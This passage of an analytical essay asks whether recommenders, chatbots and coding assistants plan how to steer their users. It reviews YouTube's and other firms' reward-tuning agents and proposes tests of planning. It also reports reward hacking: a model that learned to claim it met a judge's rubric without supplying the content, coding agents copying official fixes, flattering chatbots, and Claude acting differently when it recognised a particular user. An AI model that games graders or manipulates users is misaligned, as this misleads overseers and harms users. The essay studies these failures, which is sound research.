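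The hypothesis about shared videos describes only a correlation, which isn't enough for a planner to predict the effect of rewarding shares. For example, suppose half of all videos are well made. Viewers watch those for 10 minutes on average and share them 4 percent of the time, and they watch the others for 4 minutes and share them 1 percent of the time. Shared videos would then have an average watch time of 8.8 minutes and unshared ones about 7, even if sharing had no effect on watching. Rewarding shares might still raise watch time, because it would favor the well-made videos. But it might instead favor videos that people share in outrage after watching for thirty seconds, and the averages don't show which would happen.

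The reward persona would be planning over users in aggregate if it proposed rewarding shares because it expected viewers to watch more as a result. Its prompt encourages this by presenting the metrics alongside the findings from the logs and requiring a reason for each proposal.

The evidence that such predictions produced the gains is thin. The paper doesn't connect the hypothesis about sharing to any launched reward. The explanation a language model gives for a proposal may also differ from what led to it, as with the therapy chatbot's scratchpad. Most of the launched changes didn't require any idea about viewers, because a better optimizer or network structure helps the ranking model learn whatever reward it is given. Even the retuned reward settings, which had the largest local effect of the four changes in the table, came from live results alone, not offline scores. An agent could have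 found them by trying values near the best ones so far. The change most likely to have involved planning is the new reward function, which Wang and colleagues attribute to repeated analysis of how users behave.

The agents also differ from GPT-4o and the simulated therapist in how they got their goal. Wang and colleagues don't describe training Gemini's weights on YouTube's metrics. Gemini receives the metrics as instructions, and an engineer could replace them by editing the prompt, whereas changing when Cursor's Tab shows a suggestion takes more training. So reinforcement on YouTube's metrics can't explain what the agents propose, which must come from some mixture of general knowledge, findings from the logs and the results in the journal.

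The agents can also adapt without any training, because the journal keeps growing. If viewers tired of what the new reward favored, the live metrics would fall, and the agents could read about the drop and propose something else. But a simple rule of abandoning whatever scores badly would also respond to the drop.

### Planning for the average viewer and for one person

The page-writing model at the imaginary shop chose a page for one visitor at a time. An agent that plans in aggregate would choose the configuration Φ with the highest predicted *M*, a result for all viewers together. It doesn't need to predict how any particular person will respond, and it never interacts with viewers individually. It acts on a daily schedule for everyone in the experiment and may wait days for the results.

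A good average result can hide harm to a minority of viewers. Suppose a new reward raises viewing by 0.1 percent for 99 percent of viewers and lowers it by 5 percent for the rest, who find the new recommendations unpleasant. If every viewer counts equally, the average rises by 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 5, or about 0.05 percent, the same as the YouTube-wide gain from the new reward function. A reward could also harm a small group by leading them to watch far more than they want to, and the average would then be even higher.

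The ranking model turns a decision about users in aggregate into different recommendations for each viewer. If the reward favors active engagement, the model may learn that one kind of viewer engages most after videos about a hobby and another after videos that make them angry. The agent that wrote the reward may have had no prediction about angry viewers, and the ranking model has no representation of anger. Together they could still steer those viewers quite precisely, because the agent chooses which behavior to reward and the ranking model learns which videos elicit it from each person. Finding out how much of this was planned would require examining both the agent and the ranking model.

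### What happens without the journal

Wang and colleagues tested how much the agent depends on past results by changing the history in its prompt. Each version made six runs and explored 70 ideas per run. The table shows the loss on a standardized scale, with lower numbers better:

| Version | Standardized loss |
|---|---|
| Full history, best results first | −0.84 (−1.70 to −0.01) |
| Five best results only | −0.72 (−1.49 to 0.05) |
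| Full history, in order of date | 0.06 (−0.93 to 1.05) |
| Best result only | 0.11 (−0.76 to 0.98) |
| No history | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.16) |

The agent did nearly two standard deviations worse without any history. This is good evidence that it uses past results, since the language model and the task were otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the full sorted history is better than a shortened or unsorted one, but the intervals for these versions overlap so much that the data barely support this. The five best results seem to have worked about as well as the full history.

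The experiment covered only the optimizer and its settings, and the score was the offline loss, which the software computes from existing logs. An agent that reads that a learning rate of 0.1 gave a worse loss than 0.005 can use this to pick its next value without any response from viewers. The result therefore shows that the agent learns from feedback about a training program, but it does not show how the agent handles information about viewers. Testing whether it learns about people from the live metrics in the journal would require an experiment that varies those metrics.

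### Similar agents at other companies

Other companies have built agents that do parts of the same job, and they have left different decisions to people. At Meta, the agent in *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the settings of a live video recommender, and the one in *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) rewrites a model for ranking search suggestions. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports on a system for the Chinese company NetEase's gaming-community app. The agent in *A/B Agent* proposes strategies for recommending products and runs live tests at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

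| System | Agents decide | People decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (YouTube) | What to change, train and test live | Initial idea, metrics, final review |
| *A/B Agent* (Kuaishou) | Strategies, settings, whether a result is good | Whether a strategy endangers the system |
| Azhar and colleagues (Meta) | How to divide a fixed budget on the live service | Objective, budget, supervision |
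| Li and colleagues (Meta) | Which model changes to keep, by offline score | Objective, search direction, final model, live test |
| Zhang and colleagues (NetEase) | Which candidates to build and put forward | What enters live tests and what launches |

Kuaishou's agent produced the largest reported gain. After eight days of tuning, its fifth strategy raised the value of sales by 4.829 percent (interval 2.38 to 7.27). Human experts spent 14 days on a strategy that raised it by 2.679 percent (interval −0.22 to 5.58). If these are 95 percent intervals from independent tests, the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the agent may not have beaten the experts. The agent's strategy raised the number of orders by 1.1 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the experts' strategy, so most of the agent's gain seems to have come from larger orders.

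The same paper has some evidence that language models can anticipate live results. A separate model rated strategies from their descriptions, and its overall ratings correlated with the strategies' live effects at 0.67. When one strategy had raised the core metric and another had lowered it, the model rated the successful one higher about 87 percent of the time. It may have done this mainly by recognizing badly designed strategies, since the most predictive rating was for correctness, which covers technical soundness and fit to the setting. Winning strategies averaged 7.3 on correctness and losing ones 3.3. The ratings could also reflect some understanding of shoppers.

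CORAL shows more clearly how an agent can respond to live results while its weights stay fixed. Every three days, the agent reads the effect of its last decision and reallocates a budget among the sources that supply candidate videos. Its first attempt slightly raised watch time. In the second round, it shifted the budget too aggressively and the gain disappeared. After several more cycles, its allocation raised viewing sessions by 0.16 percent and watch time by 0.15 percent. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the agent learned or was lucky, and a comparison with an agent that had no memory of its decisions would help.

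Azhar and colleagues then had the agent set separate budgets for different groups of users. For new users with little history, it moved budget toward sources that rely on a video's content and the current context, and their sessions rose by 0.23 percent. This moves from steering the average viewer toward steering one person, though the groups are still very broad. A conventional program, outside the language model's control, keeps each allocation within budget, which is a firmer limit than a guardrail written into a prompt.

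People have much more control in *MLE Agents*. The agent tried 1,097 changes and kept 325 based on offline scores, without running any live experiments. Engineers then tested the final model on users, and searches rose by 0.23 percent, plus or minus 0.15. An earlier version of the agent's objective rewarded it for predicting clicks, and it raised its score by getting better at trivially easy cases. Li and colleagues therefore gave more weight to what users did after clicking, which had tracked live results better in past experiments. The engineers supplied this knowledge about users through their choice of score.

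More searches aren't necessarily good for users, as Bing's managers recognized when they chose to minimize queries per task. The suggestions appear when someone taps the search bar, before they type anything, so people may not have planned to make some of the extra searches. Measures of what users did afterwards also improved, but Li and colleagues describe them only as "directionally positive". The new model also made the page appear more slowly, and the agent's objective didn't include this delay.

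With this many experiments, some changes look good by chance. If each winner becomes the baseline for the next experiment, those changes enter the code, later ones build on them, and the record shows steady progress that nobody can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". NetEase's engineers limit it by deciding which candidates go to live tests, which give them another chance to catch a false gain.

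In another Kuaishou system, agents do nearly all of the work. *AgentX* (2026) reports that three agents turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks and raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561 percent, with guardrails and human review still in place. The system already uses records of past experiments to revise the agents' prompts. The paper also describes those records as data for training the underlying language model, in which case the results of live tests would also change the model's weights.

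## How the cases differ, and how to test whether a model plans over users

It is unclear whether the chatbots and coding models planned over users, just as it is unclear whether YouTube's agents planned over viewers. The four questions from the opening section narrow down where the steering came from in each case, but they can't establish whether a model plans over users, because the published accounts don't include the experiments that would distinguish planning from reinforced behavior.

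### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What proposes changes | When information about users enters | Horizon | Would the software change if testing and training stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's headlines | Employees | After experiments, apart from employees' guesses | Weeks | No |
| Simulated news service | Each recommender's training | After each click, and when the outer loop compares scores | One click in training, ten steps in the outer loop | No |
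| Long-run recommenders | Reinforcement learning | After simulated clicks, which train forecasts of later ones | A whole session | No, though they respond to each user's clicks |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's staff, and variation in the model's responses | After ratings and an A/B test, perhaps also through a reward model | One response in training, longer in the A/B test | Unknown |
| Chatbots with simulated users | Chance variation in replies | After ratings | One reply or a short conversation | Probably not |
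| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Variation in the models' output | After programmers react, though Tab may also estimate acceptance | From one keypress to about an hour | Unknown |
| YouTube's agents | Language-model agents | After live tests, and before them through queries of user logs | Days or weeks | The agents' proposals could, but not the live ranking model |

Only the Bing case involves selection alone. The winning headline format contains no information about anyone, and any foresight behind it came from employees. Selection also produced the extra drift in the simulated news service, but the recommenders there had learned to predict clicks.

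Reinforced behavior is enough to explain what GPT-4o, the simulated therapist and Composer did. It probably explains Tab too, unless Tab internally estimates how likely users are to accept a suggestion, as its developers presume it does.

The news recommenders, the long-run recommenders and YouTube's ranking model all contain explicit predictions of users' responses. A recommender that shows the article with the highest predicted chance of a click plans over users in a very limited sense, because it looks only one step ahead and has no other method to try if people stop clicking. YouTube's agents come closest to planning in a fuller sense, because they have a stated goal and can write down claims about viewers as reasons for a change.

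The longest horizons are mostly in companies' comparisons between models, which run for days or weeks. Steering that fits individuals most closely often comes from models that learned from a single reaction. Long-run recommenders are the exception, because their own training credits later clicks.

### Agents as systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the last question in the table. It defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive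 to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75 percent of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90 percent of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. They also swap if the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A mouse that goes right out of habit does just as well at first but keeps going right after either change.

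In a product, users' responses correspond to the ice, since they determine what an action leads to. Whether the definition counts a system as an agent then depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat whose heater someone has converted to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy can't adapt.

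Suppose programmers begin to reject every suggestion longer than five lines. Cursor's training program receives the rejections and can produce a Tab model that makes fewer long suggestions. The pipeline passes the test, although the existing model may keep making long suggestions until Cursor replaces it. Bing's pipeline also passes, because a new experiment would show that people had stopped clicking on long headlines. By this standard, almost any company that keeps testing its product on users runs an agent, regardless of what the model inside the product does.

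The boundary also affects safety claims. An earlier analysis, led by one of the same researchers, proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks a user model predicts instead of on actual clicks, and concluded that the recommender would then have no incentive to influence people's opinions. But companies commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If recommendations began to affect opinions differently, the clicks would change, which would change the model's predictions and eventually the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that on this reading the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

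Dividing a system too finely can hide its agency. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic forecasts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those forecasts to choose actions. An analysis that treats only the critic as an agent finds no incentive to influence the outcome, although the critic and actor together do influence it. Examining a chatbot separately from the reward model that scored it could hide agency in the same way. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes.

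A frozen language model can sometimes pass a test that a frozen thermostat can't, because the model's prompt can describe what has changed. Researchers can therefore test the model separately from the pipeline that trained it.

### Four tests

In each of these tests, researchers keep the model's weights fixed, so that no training program can supply the new behavior.

| Test | Prediction for a planner | Prediction for reinforced behavior |
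|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that users now respond differently | It changes its actions to suit the new responses | It repeats the old actions as long as the old cues are present |
| Block its usual means | It finds another route to the same result, possibly one that training never rewarded | It retries, gives up or uses a fallback that training rewarded |
| Offer a small loss now for a larger gain later | It accepts if the gain falls within its horizon | It does whatever scored well in similar situations |
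| Find a predicted response inside the model and alter it | It chooses an action that suits the altered prediction | It contains no such prediction, or acts the same after the edit |

Researchers could test the simulated therapist by intercepting every reply that approves of a harmful plan and asking for a different one. A chatbot that was planning to win high ratings might then praise something else about the user. A new behavior also appeared when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data, but training had a chance to reward it. In this test, the chatbot would have to find the new behavior without further training. A chatbot that fails to do so may still have been planning but lacked the ability to use another route, so researchers should first check that it can use that route when asked.

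Researchers could test whether a chatbot will accept a lower rating now for a higher total later by telling it how a user will rate three replies. If it flatters the user each time, the ratings are 7, 7 and 7, for a total of 21. If it starts with a candid reply, they are 5, 9 and 9, for a total of 23. A planner that looks three replies ahead starts with the candid reply, but one that looks only one reply ahead starts with flattery, so failing this test doesn't rule out planning.

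Passing the test is weak evidence that a model plans over users if training already rewarded the same sacrifice, as it did for the long-run recommender that showed political articles first. The researchers should therefore test the chatbot with ratings that were not used in its training, then reverse those ratings to see whether it returns to flattery.

Altering a predicted response gives the most direct evidence, because it tests whether the prediction causes the action. But it requires access to the model's internals and a way to find the prediction.

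### A coding assistant whose user dislikes questions

Suppose researchers want to know whether a frozen assistant predicts its user's reactions. Like Composer, the assistant learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. As in the earlier example, a kept edit scores 0.75, a rejected edit scores -0.25 and a question scores 0, so the assistant asks whenever the user is less than 25 percent likely to keep the edit.

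The researchers then add a note to the prompt, which states that this user has come to dislike clarifying questions and gives bad ratings for them. Suppose a question now costs 0.2. An edit with a chance *p* of being kept is worth *p* − 0.25, so editing beats asking whenever *p* is above 5 percent. The researchers can estimate *p* from how often users kept similar edits in the past, and compare what the assistant does at different values:

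| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Before the note | Planner after the note | Reinforced behavior after the note | Model that obeys the note as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Asks | Asks | Asks | Edits |
| 15% | Asks | Edits | Asks | Edits |
| 40% | Edits | Edits | Edits | Edits |

A planner can fail this test because its beliefs about the user are out of date. It may discount the note or lose track of it in a long prompt. The researchers can check by asking the assistant how this user would respond to a question. If it still predicts a friendly answer, the failure doesn't show whether it plans. If it predicts a bad rating and asks a question anyway, that is better evidence of a habit. The researchers could also replace the note with a few earlier sessions in which the user reacted badly to questions.

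Instructions can also hide planning. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*, a forum post, suggests that following instructions and adapting to a user may compete. An assistant instructed to ask about every ambiguous request might therefore keep asking even when it expects a bad rating.

A model can also pass without having any goal of its own. The note is almost a request, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as "don't ask me questions" and comply. The 3 percent row helps detect this, because a model that always complies will stop asking questions even where asking is still the better choice. But a model could comply more selectively and look like the planner.

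A better version makes the user's wishes conflict with the metric. Suppose the note states that the user dislikes questions but keeps 90 percent of the edits that follow a question, compared with 15 percent of other edits. An assistant that aims to get its edits kept should go on asking, while one that does what the user wants should stop. The prompt must not mention kept edits as a goal, because an assistant that goes on asking may then be planning toward a goal that the researchers gave it, as with YouTube's agents.

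### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have built general measures of how strongly a model pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

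In one task, the model measures blocks with a noisy instrument, then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose there are four blocks, each equally likely to be any height from 5 to 10 centimeters. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. If the model measures well enough to reach 16.8 centimeters but builds only 16.2, it has gained 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimeters over that average, so its score is 0.67. The researchers estimate full ability by testing the model on each part of the task separately, so that they don't mistake a lack of skill for a lack of effort.

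Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but did not close the gap.

Another of their tasks resembles blocking a model's usual means of reaching a goal. The model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can then rebuild or give up. Models that scored higher on the main measure also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Rebuilding shows persistence, but a reinforced habit can persist too, so to show that it plans, a model would need to find a different way to build.

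The study has little bearing on whether products plan over users. Its models date from April 2025 or earlier, all its tasks involve blocks, and it measures only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which language models didn't try to improve the outcome of a conversation over several turns. That work is closer to the third test, but its models are even older.

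In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model ignores a familiar means to a goal once it no longer helps. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through small grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

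The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, it mostly acted on what its moves would achieve but sometimes followed that old association instead. Results for a coding assistant could be similarly mixed, so researchers should report how often the assistant adapts instead of classifying it as a planner or a non-planner.

Some philosophers doubt that any such measure can be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize a measure based on how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a certain goal. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a hungry mouse from one that wanders at random. It is also unclear how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want a particular piece of cheese,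 any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

The same problem affects the coding assistant, which could be aiming for good ratings, edits that users keep, or short sessions. The four tests partly avoid this problem because they compare a model's behavior before and after a specific change, but the tester still has to assume a candidate goal for each one. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that mutual influence makes goals much harder to model. In their example, two mice compete for the cheese and each has to reason about what the other will do. Users likewise learn what a product does and respond to it, so a test that treats their responses as fixed may give misleading results.

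### Looking for user models and plans inside language models

Researchers must find a model's representation of the user before they can alter the response it predicts from that user. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in the internal states of several open-weight chatbots that correspond to a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. But a model may represent these traits without predicting what the user will do.

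In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) read and rewrote such representations. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 traits such as income, trust in AI and whether the user meant harm. They trained one small component to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. Training continued until the second copy's answers were similar to the first's.

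In Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting these numbers changed 78 percent of answers about the chosen trait to the intended value. Editing the original internal state in the same direction changed 21 percent, and random edits of the same size changed 13 percent. Rewriting the numbers also changed 37 percent of answers about other traits, so the method was only partly specific to the chosen trait.

Editing the model's estimate of the user from hostile to benign also reduced its refusal rate on the same harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent. Editing its estimate of the user's gender had about as little effect as a random edit. This is good evidence that the model's estimate of its user helps cause its behavior. An estimate that someone is hostile comes close to a forecast of what they would do with an answer, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. It also used only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

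Another of their results complicates the test with the note. Programs that read traits from internal states scored 0.99 out of 1 for Llama when the prompt stated or strongly hinted at the trait, as in the programs' training data. They scored only 0.43 on traits the model had inferred from natural conversations. Telling an assistant that its user dislikes questions may therefore produce a different internal state from letting it infer this from conversation.

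Larger models also adapt to who they are talking to, and rarely mention it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues showed Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that can put the user's email address in the prompt. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5.0 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

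Claude mentioned recognizing the user in its reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84 percent, though the researchers could read only summaries of that reasoning for these models. Searching a model's written reasoning for predictions about users may therefore miss much of what affects its behavior. But Askell's name could work as a cue, like the red armband that marked gullible users in the simulated therapy experiment, so the changes in Claude's behavior don't show that it predicted how she would react.

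Most evidence of planning comes from tasks that don't involve people. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to reconstruct a grid and a model's next moves from the model's internal state. The best reconstruction of the grid labeled about 70 percent of squares correctly, and 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58 percent of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves if the reconstruction had been the real grid. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, as one would expect of a planner with false beliefs.

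The best program predicted the next move 66 percent of the time from the model's state just after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The program got five moves in a row right 7.3 percent of the time from the model's state before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison because a path through an open grid often repeats the same move. Arghal and colleagues also cite several studies in which language models chose later words before writing the ones in between, but a model can plan its text this way without predicting anyone's reaction to it.

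The researchers had less success altering these representations. Editing a single layer of the network at the positions where they had read the grid did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, at certain positions in the text. Information that researchers can decode from a model may therefore play little part in its decisions, or it may be spread too widely for a simple edit to reach. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tests separately, for geometric drawings, whether researchers can read information from a model and whether they can steer the model with it.

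An edit to a model's internal state can work in one conversation and fail in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers used an edit to make a model answer as though every question concerned a fact. The edit worked in an empty prompt, but it had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. A test of planning should therefore try its edit in the kind of conversation where the behavior occurs.

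Researchers need pairs of conversations in which the user is the same and only their likely reaction differs, so that they can find a predicted response rather than a user trait. The coding assistant's user could be equally skilled and polite in both, but keep the edits that follow a question from the assistant in one and reject them in the other. The researchers would look for a difference in the model's internal state and transfer it from one conversation to the other. If the assistant then started or stopped asking questions to match, that would be strong evidence that it chooses its actions by predicting how its user will react.

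## Would a coding system rewarded on deployed metrics become a consequentialist agent?

Tests on a finished model can't show whether training on deployed metrics tends to produce planners in the first place. The argument that it does has five premises. They concern a coding system that starts as a pretrained language model and earns reward when programmers keep its edits, seem satisfied and come back:

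1. Deployed metrics reward effects that pass through people, as well as better code.
2. Influencing people is sometimes cheaper than writing better code.
3. Training can find such influence although the metrics are noisy and delayed.
4. Across varied users and long tasks, predicting people's responses earns more than reinforced behavior does.
5. What the system learns carries over to new situations as the pursuit of outcomes.

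If all five are true, programmers who learned to spot the system's usual trick would soon face a new one. If predicting their responses doesn't increase its reward, or what the system learns doesn't generalize, it could still steer programmers, but only through habits that lose their effect as people notice them. The evidence for steering by habit is fairly good. The evidence for the rest is mostly indirect, and the most striking part comes from models that were trying to satisfy automated graders.

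### Programmers as part of the measurement

Let *c* be the chance that an edit is correct, *k* the chance that a programmer keeps a correct edit, and *f* the chance that they keep a faulty one. The share of edits that programmers keep is then

*c* · *k* + (1 − *c*) · *f*

The metric rewards better code, which raises *c*. It also rewards a reassuring summary or a change spread over too many files to read, either of which can raise *f* without improving the code.

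Companies measure users' behavior because tests, though objective, miss much of what users want. A company could reward a coding system only for passing tests, but it may still choose between finished models by how programmers respond. Composer's needless questions raised its reward but took up programmers' time, which the reward didn't include.

### What influence costs

If 80 percent of a model's edits are correct, and programmers keep 95 percent of the correct edits and 40 percent of the faulty ones, they keep 84 percent overall. If the model improves until 85 percent of its edits are correct, they keep 86.75 percent. If it instead learns to write summaries so confident that programmers keep 60 percent of the faulty edits, they keep 88 percent. Learning to sound confident is probably also easier than learning to avoid a quarter of the faulty edits.

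The gain from influence is (1 − *c*) times the rise in *f*, so it shrinks as the code gets better. With 98 percent of edits correct, the same confident summaries would add only 0.4 points. This is a good reason to doubt that influence will remain an easy way to raise the metric. However, companies tend to give better models harder tasks, which keeps *c* well below 1, and influence adds the most on tasks that a model often gets wrong.

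*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a clear case of a model influencing its evaluator instead of doing the work, although the evaluator was another language model rather than a person. The researchers trained models to answer science questions, and the judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. One model increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without supplying the content. After 600 training steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 percent of its answers. When the same judge regraded those answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

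A second model, with different preparatory training, had only 1.7 percent of its answers flagged and scored 0.889 after regrading. Influencing the judge was therefore not the best strategy available, but the first model learned it anyway. It may have picked this up at the start of its training, when it imitated answers written to satisfy the rubric. Programmers should be harder to convince than this judge, since they can run the code.

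The easiest trick may also not involve people at all. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents looked up the official fix in a project's version history, or copied the missing function from leftover files. The researchers responded by deleting the history and the copies. This shortcut matters less in a live product, because a programmer who asks for a new feature usually has no finished version for the agent to find. Closing off such shortcuts leaves the agent fewer alternatives to influencing people, though it doesn't make influencing them any easier.

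### How much a metric can teach

A rough way to compare training signals is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Choosing one variant out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The figures below are estimates of upper limits, and noise lowers all of them:

| Signal | Information, at most |
|---|---|
| One choice among 20 variants | 4.3 bits |
| A thousand such choices | About 4,300 bits |
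| One reaction to a suggestion, if programmers accept 30 percent | 0.88 bits |
| 40 million such reactions | About 35 million bits |

Cursor's Tab handled 400 million requests a day in 2025. If one request in ten leads to a suggestion that a user accepts or rejects, that makes 40 million responses a day. Training on one day of these responses could convey thousands of times as much information as a thousand A/B tests.

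A thousand choices carry about 540 bytes of information, roughly the length of a short paragraph. That is too little to build from scratch a program that models programmers and searches for ways to influence them. But a pretrained language model already has many habits from human writing, such as flattery, false confidence and changing the subject. Picking one habit out of sixteen takes only four bits, so a thousand choices could favor quite a few of them.

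In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how small a useful change to a pretrained model can be. They used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, 208 bits in total, that modify a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Its average score on six sets of math problems rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent after training all the parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it reached about 91 percent, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained score as 76 percent in its text and 88.2 percent in a table.

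So few numbers can't hold a method for solving math problems, which suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Finding the right numbers took much more information than storing them. Training on GSM8K used 90,000 rewards, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass. A thousand A/B tests would provide only a twentieth as many bits as those rewards. But at the rate assumed above, Tab would collect 90,000 reactions in about three minutes.

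Training also faces a credit assignment problem, which Cursor encountered with Composer 2.5. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on code breaks down when the reward is a single number without step-by-step verification. According to *SRPO* (2026), a single reward for success at the end of a task provides at most a fixed amount of information regardless of the task's length, while feedback on every token provides an amount that grows with it.

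Repetition partly solves this. Morris and colleagues point out that the features of an answer that correlate with reward add up over many samples, while irrelevant variation cancels out. A confident closing summary can appear in every session, so training has many chances to reinforce it if it raises reward. But a scheme with five independent steps, each taken by chance 5 percent of the time, would occur in only about three sessions out of ten million.

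Noise and delay therefore protect programmers much better against elaborate schemes than against simple habits. That protection weakens if the model can already plan the whole scheme, because it would then take the five steps together instead of finding each one separately by chance.

### When prediction beats habit

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of their 2019 work that deals with this question, describe what makes training more likely to produce a network that runs its own search. The table gives their main conditions and applies them to coding assistants:

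| Condition | Effect on inner search | In a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Search can find an answer for a case that training never covered | Codebases and users differ widely |
| Bias toward simple solutions | A search procedure can be shorter than a long list of rules | Unclear, since large models have room for many rules |
| People in the task | Predicting people's goals may build machinery that the model can reuse for goals of its own | Users' reactions determine the reward |
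| Reachability | Training moves in small steps, so each step toward search has to pay off | Pretraining may have covered much of the distance |
| Memory | Saved results make longer computations possible | Agents write out their reasoning and can save files |
| Penalty on running time | Favors ready-made rules over search | Strong while someone is typing, weak for an agent that works for hours |

They also offer a simple model of variety. Suppose an environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. The training algorithm can apply *P* bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the range of possible responses. It can spend some of them, *g*(*x*), on building a network that itself applies *x* bits in whatever situation it meets, and spread the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

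(*P* − *g*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 bits and producing a network that applies 10 bits of its own uses up 4,000 of them. With 100 kinds of situation, fixed rules get 100 bits for each kind and the searching network gets 60 + 10 = 70, so fixed rules do better. With 1,000 kinds, fixed rules get 10 bits for each and the searching network gets 6 + 10 = 16. The searching network does better once there are more than 400 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and real programmers certainly have enough in common for one rule to work for many of them.

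The model captures two opposing views of what an outer loop does. On one view, the outer loop makes inner planning unnecessary because it has already done the searching, and the network only has to carry out the resulting rules, as plants do with the heuristics that evolution gave them. A company that retrains every five hours can also replace those rules soon after users change, leaving less for an inner planner to contribute. On the other view, the outer loop selects *for* planning, just as evolution produced animals that plan. The loop can correct a rule only after the rule has failed, while a model that predicts responses can adapt to a new user in their first session.

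Which view is right for a coding assistant depends on how varied its users are, how quickly they change and how much extra training it needs to predict them. It needs little if pretraining already provides that ability. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 26 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers than those of the model it started from. When they trained on some of a study's conditions and predicted the others, the improvement was 71 percent. This suggests that a model learns most from seeing how the same kind of people respond to something similar, and a deployed assistant gets a lot of such data.

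In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on data that included individual decisions and psychological tests. They report that it estimated the size of experimental effects with 82.2 to 94.3 percent less error. This relative improvement doesn't show how much error remains, but a planner needs estimates of effect size to choose between two ways of presenting an edit.

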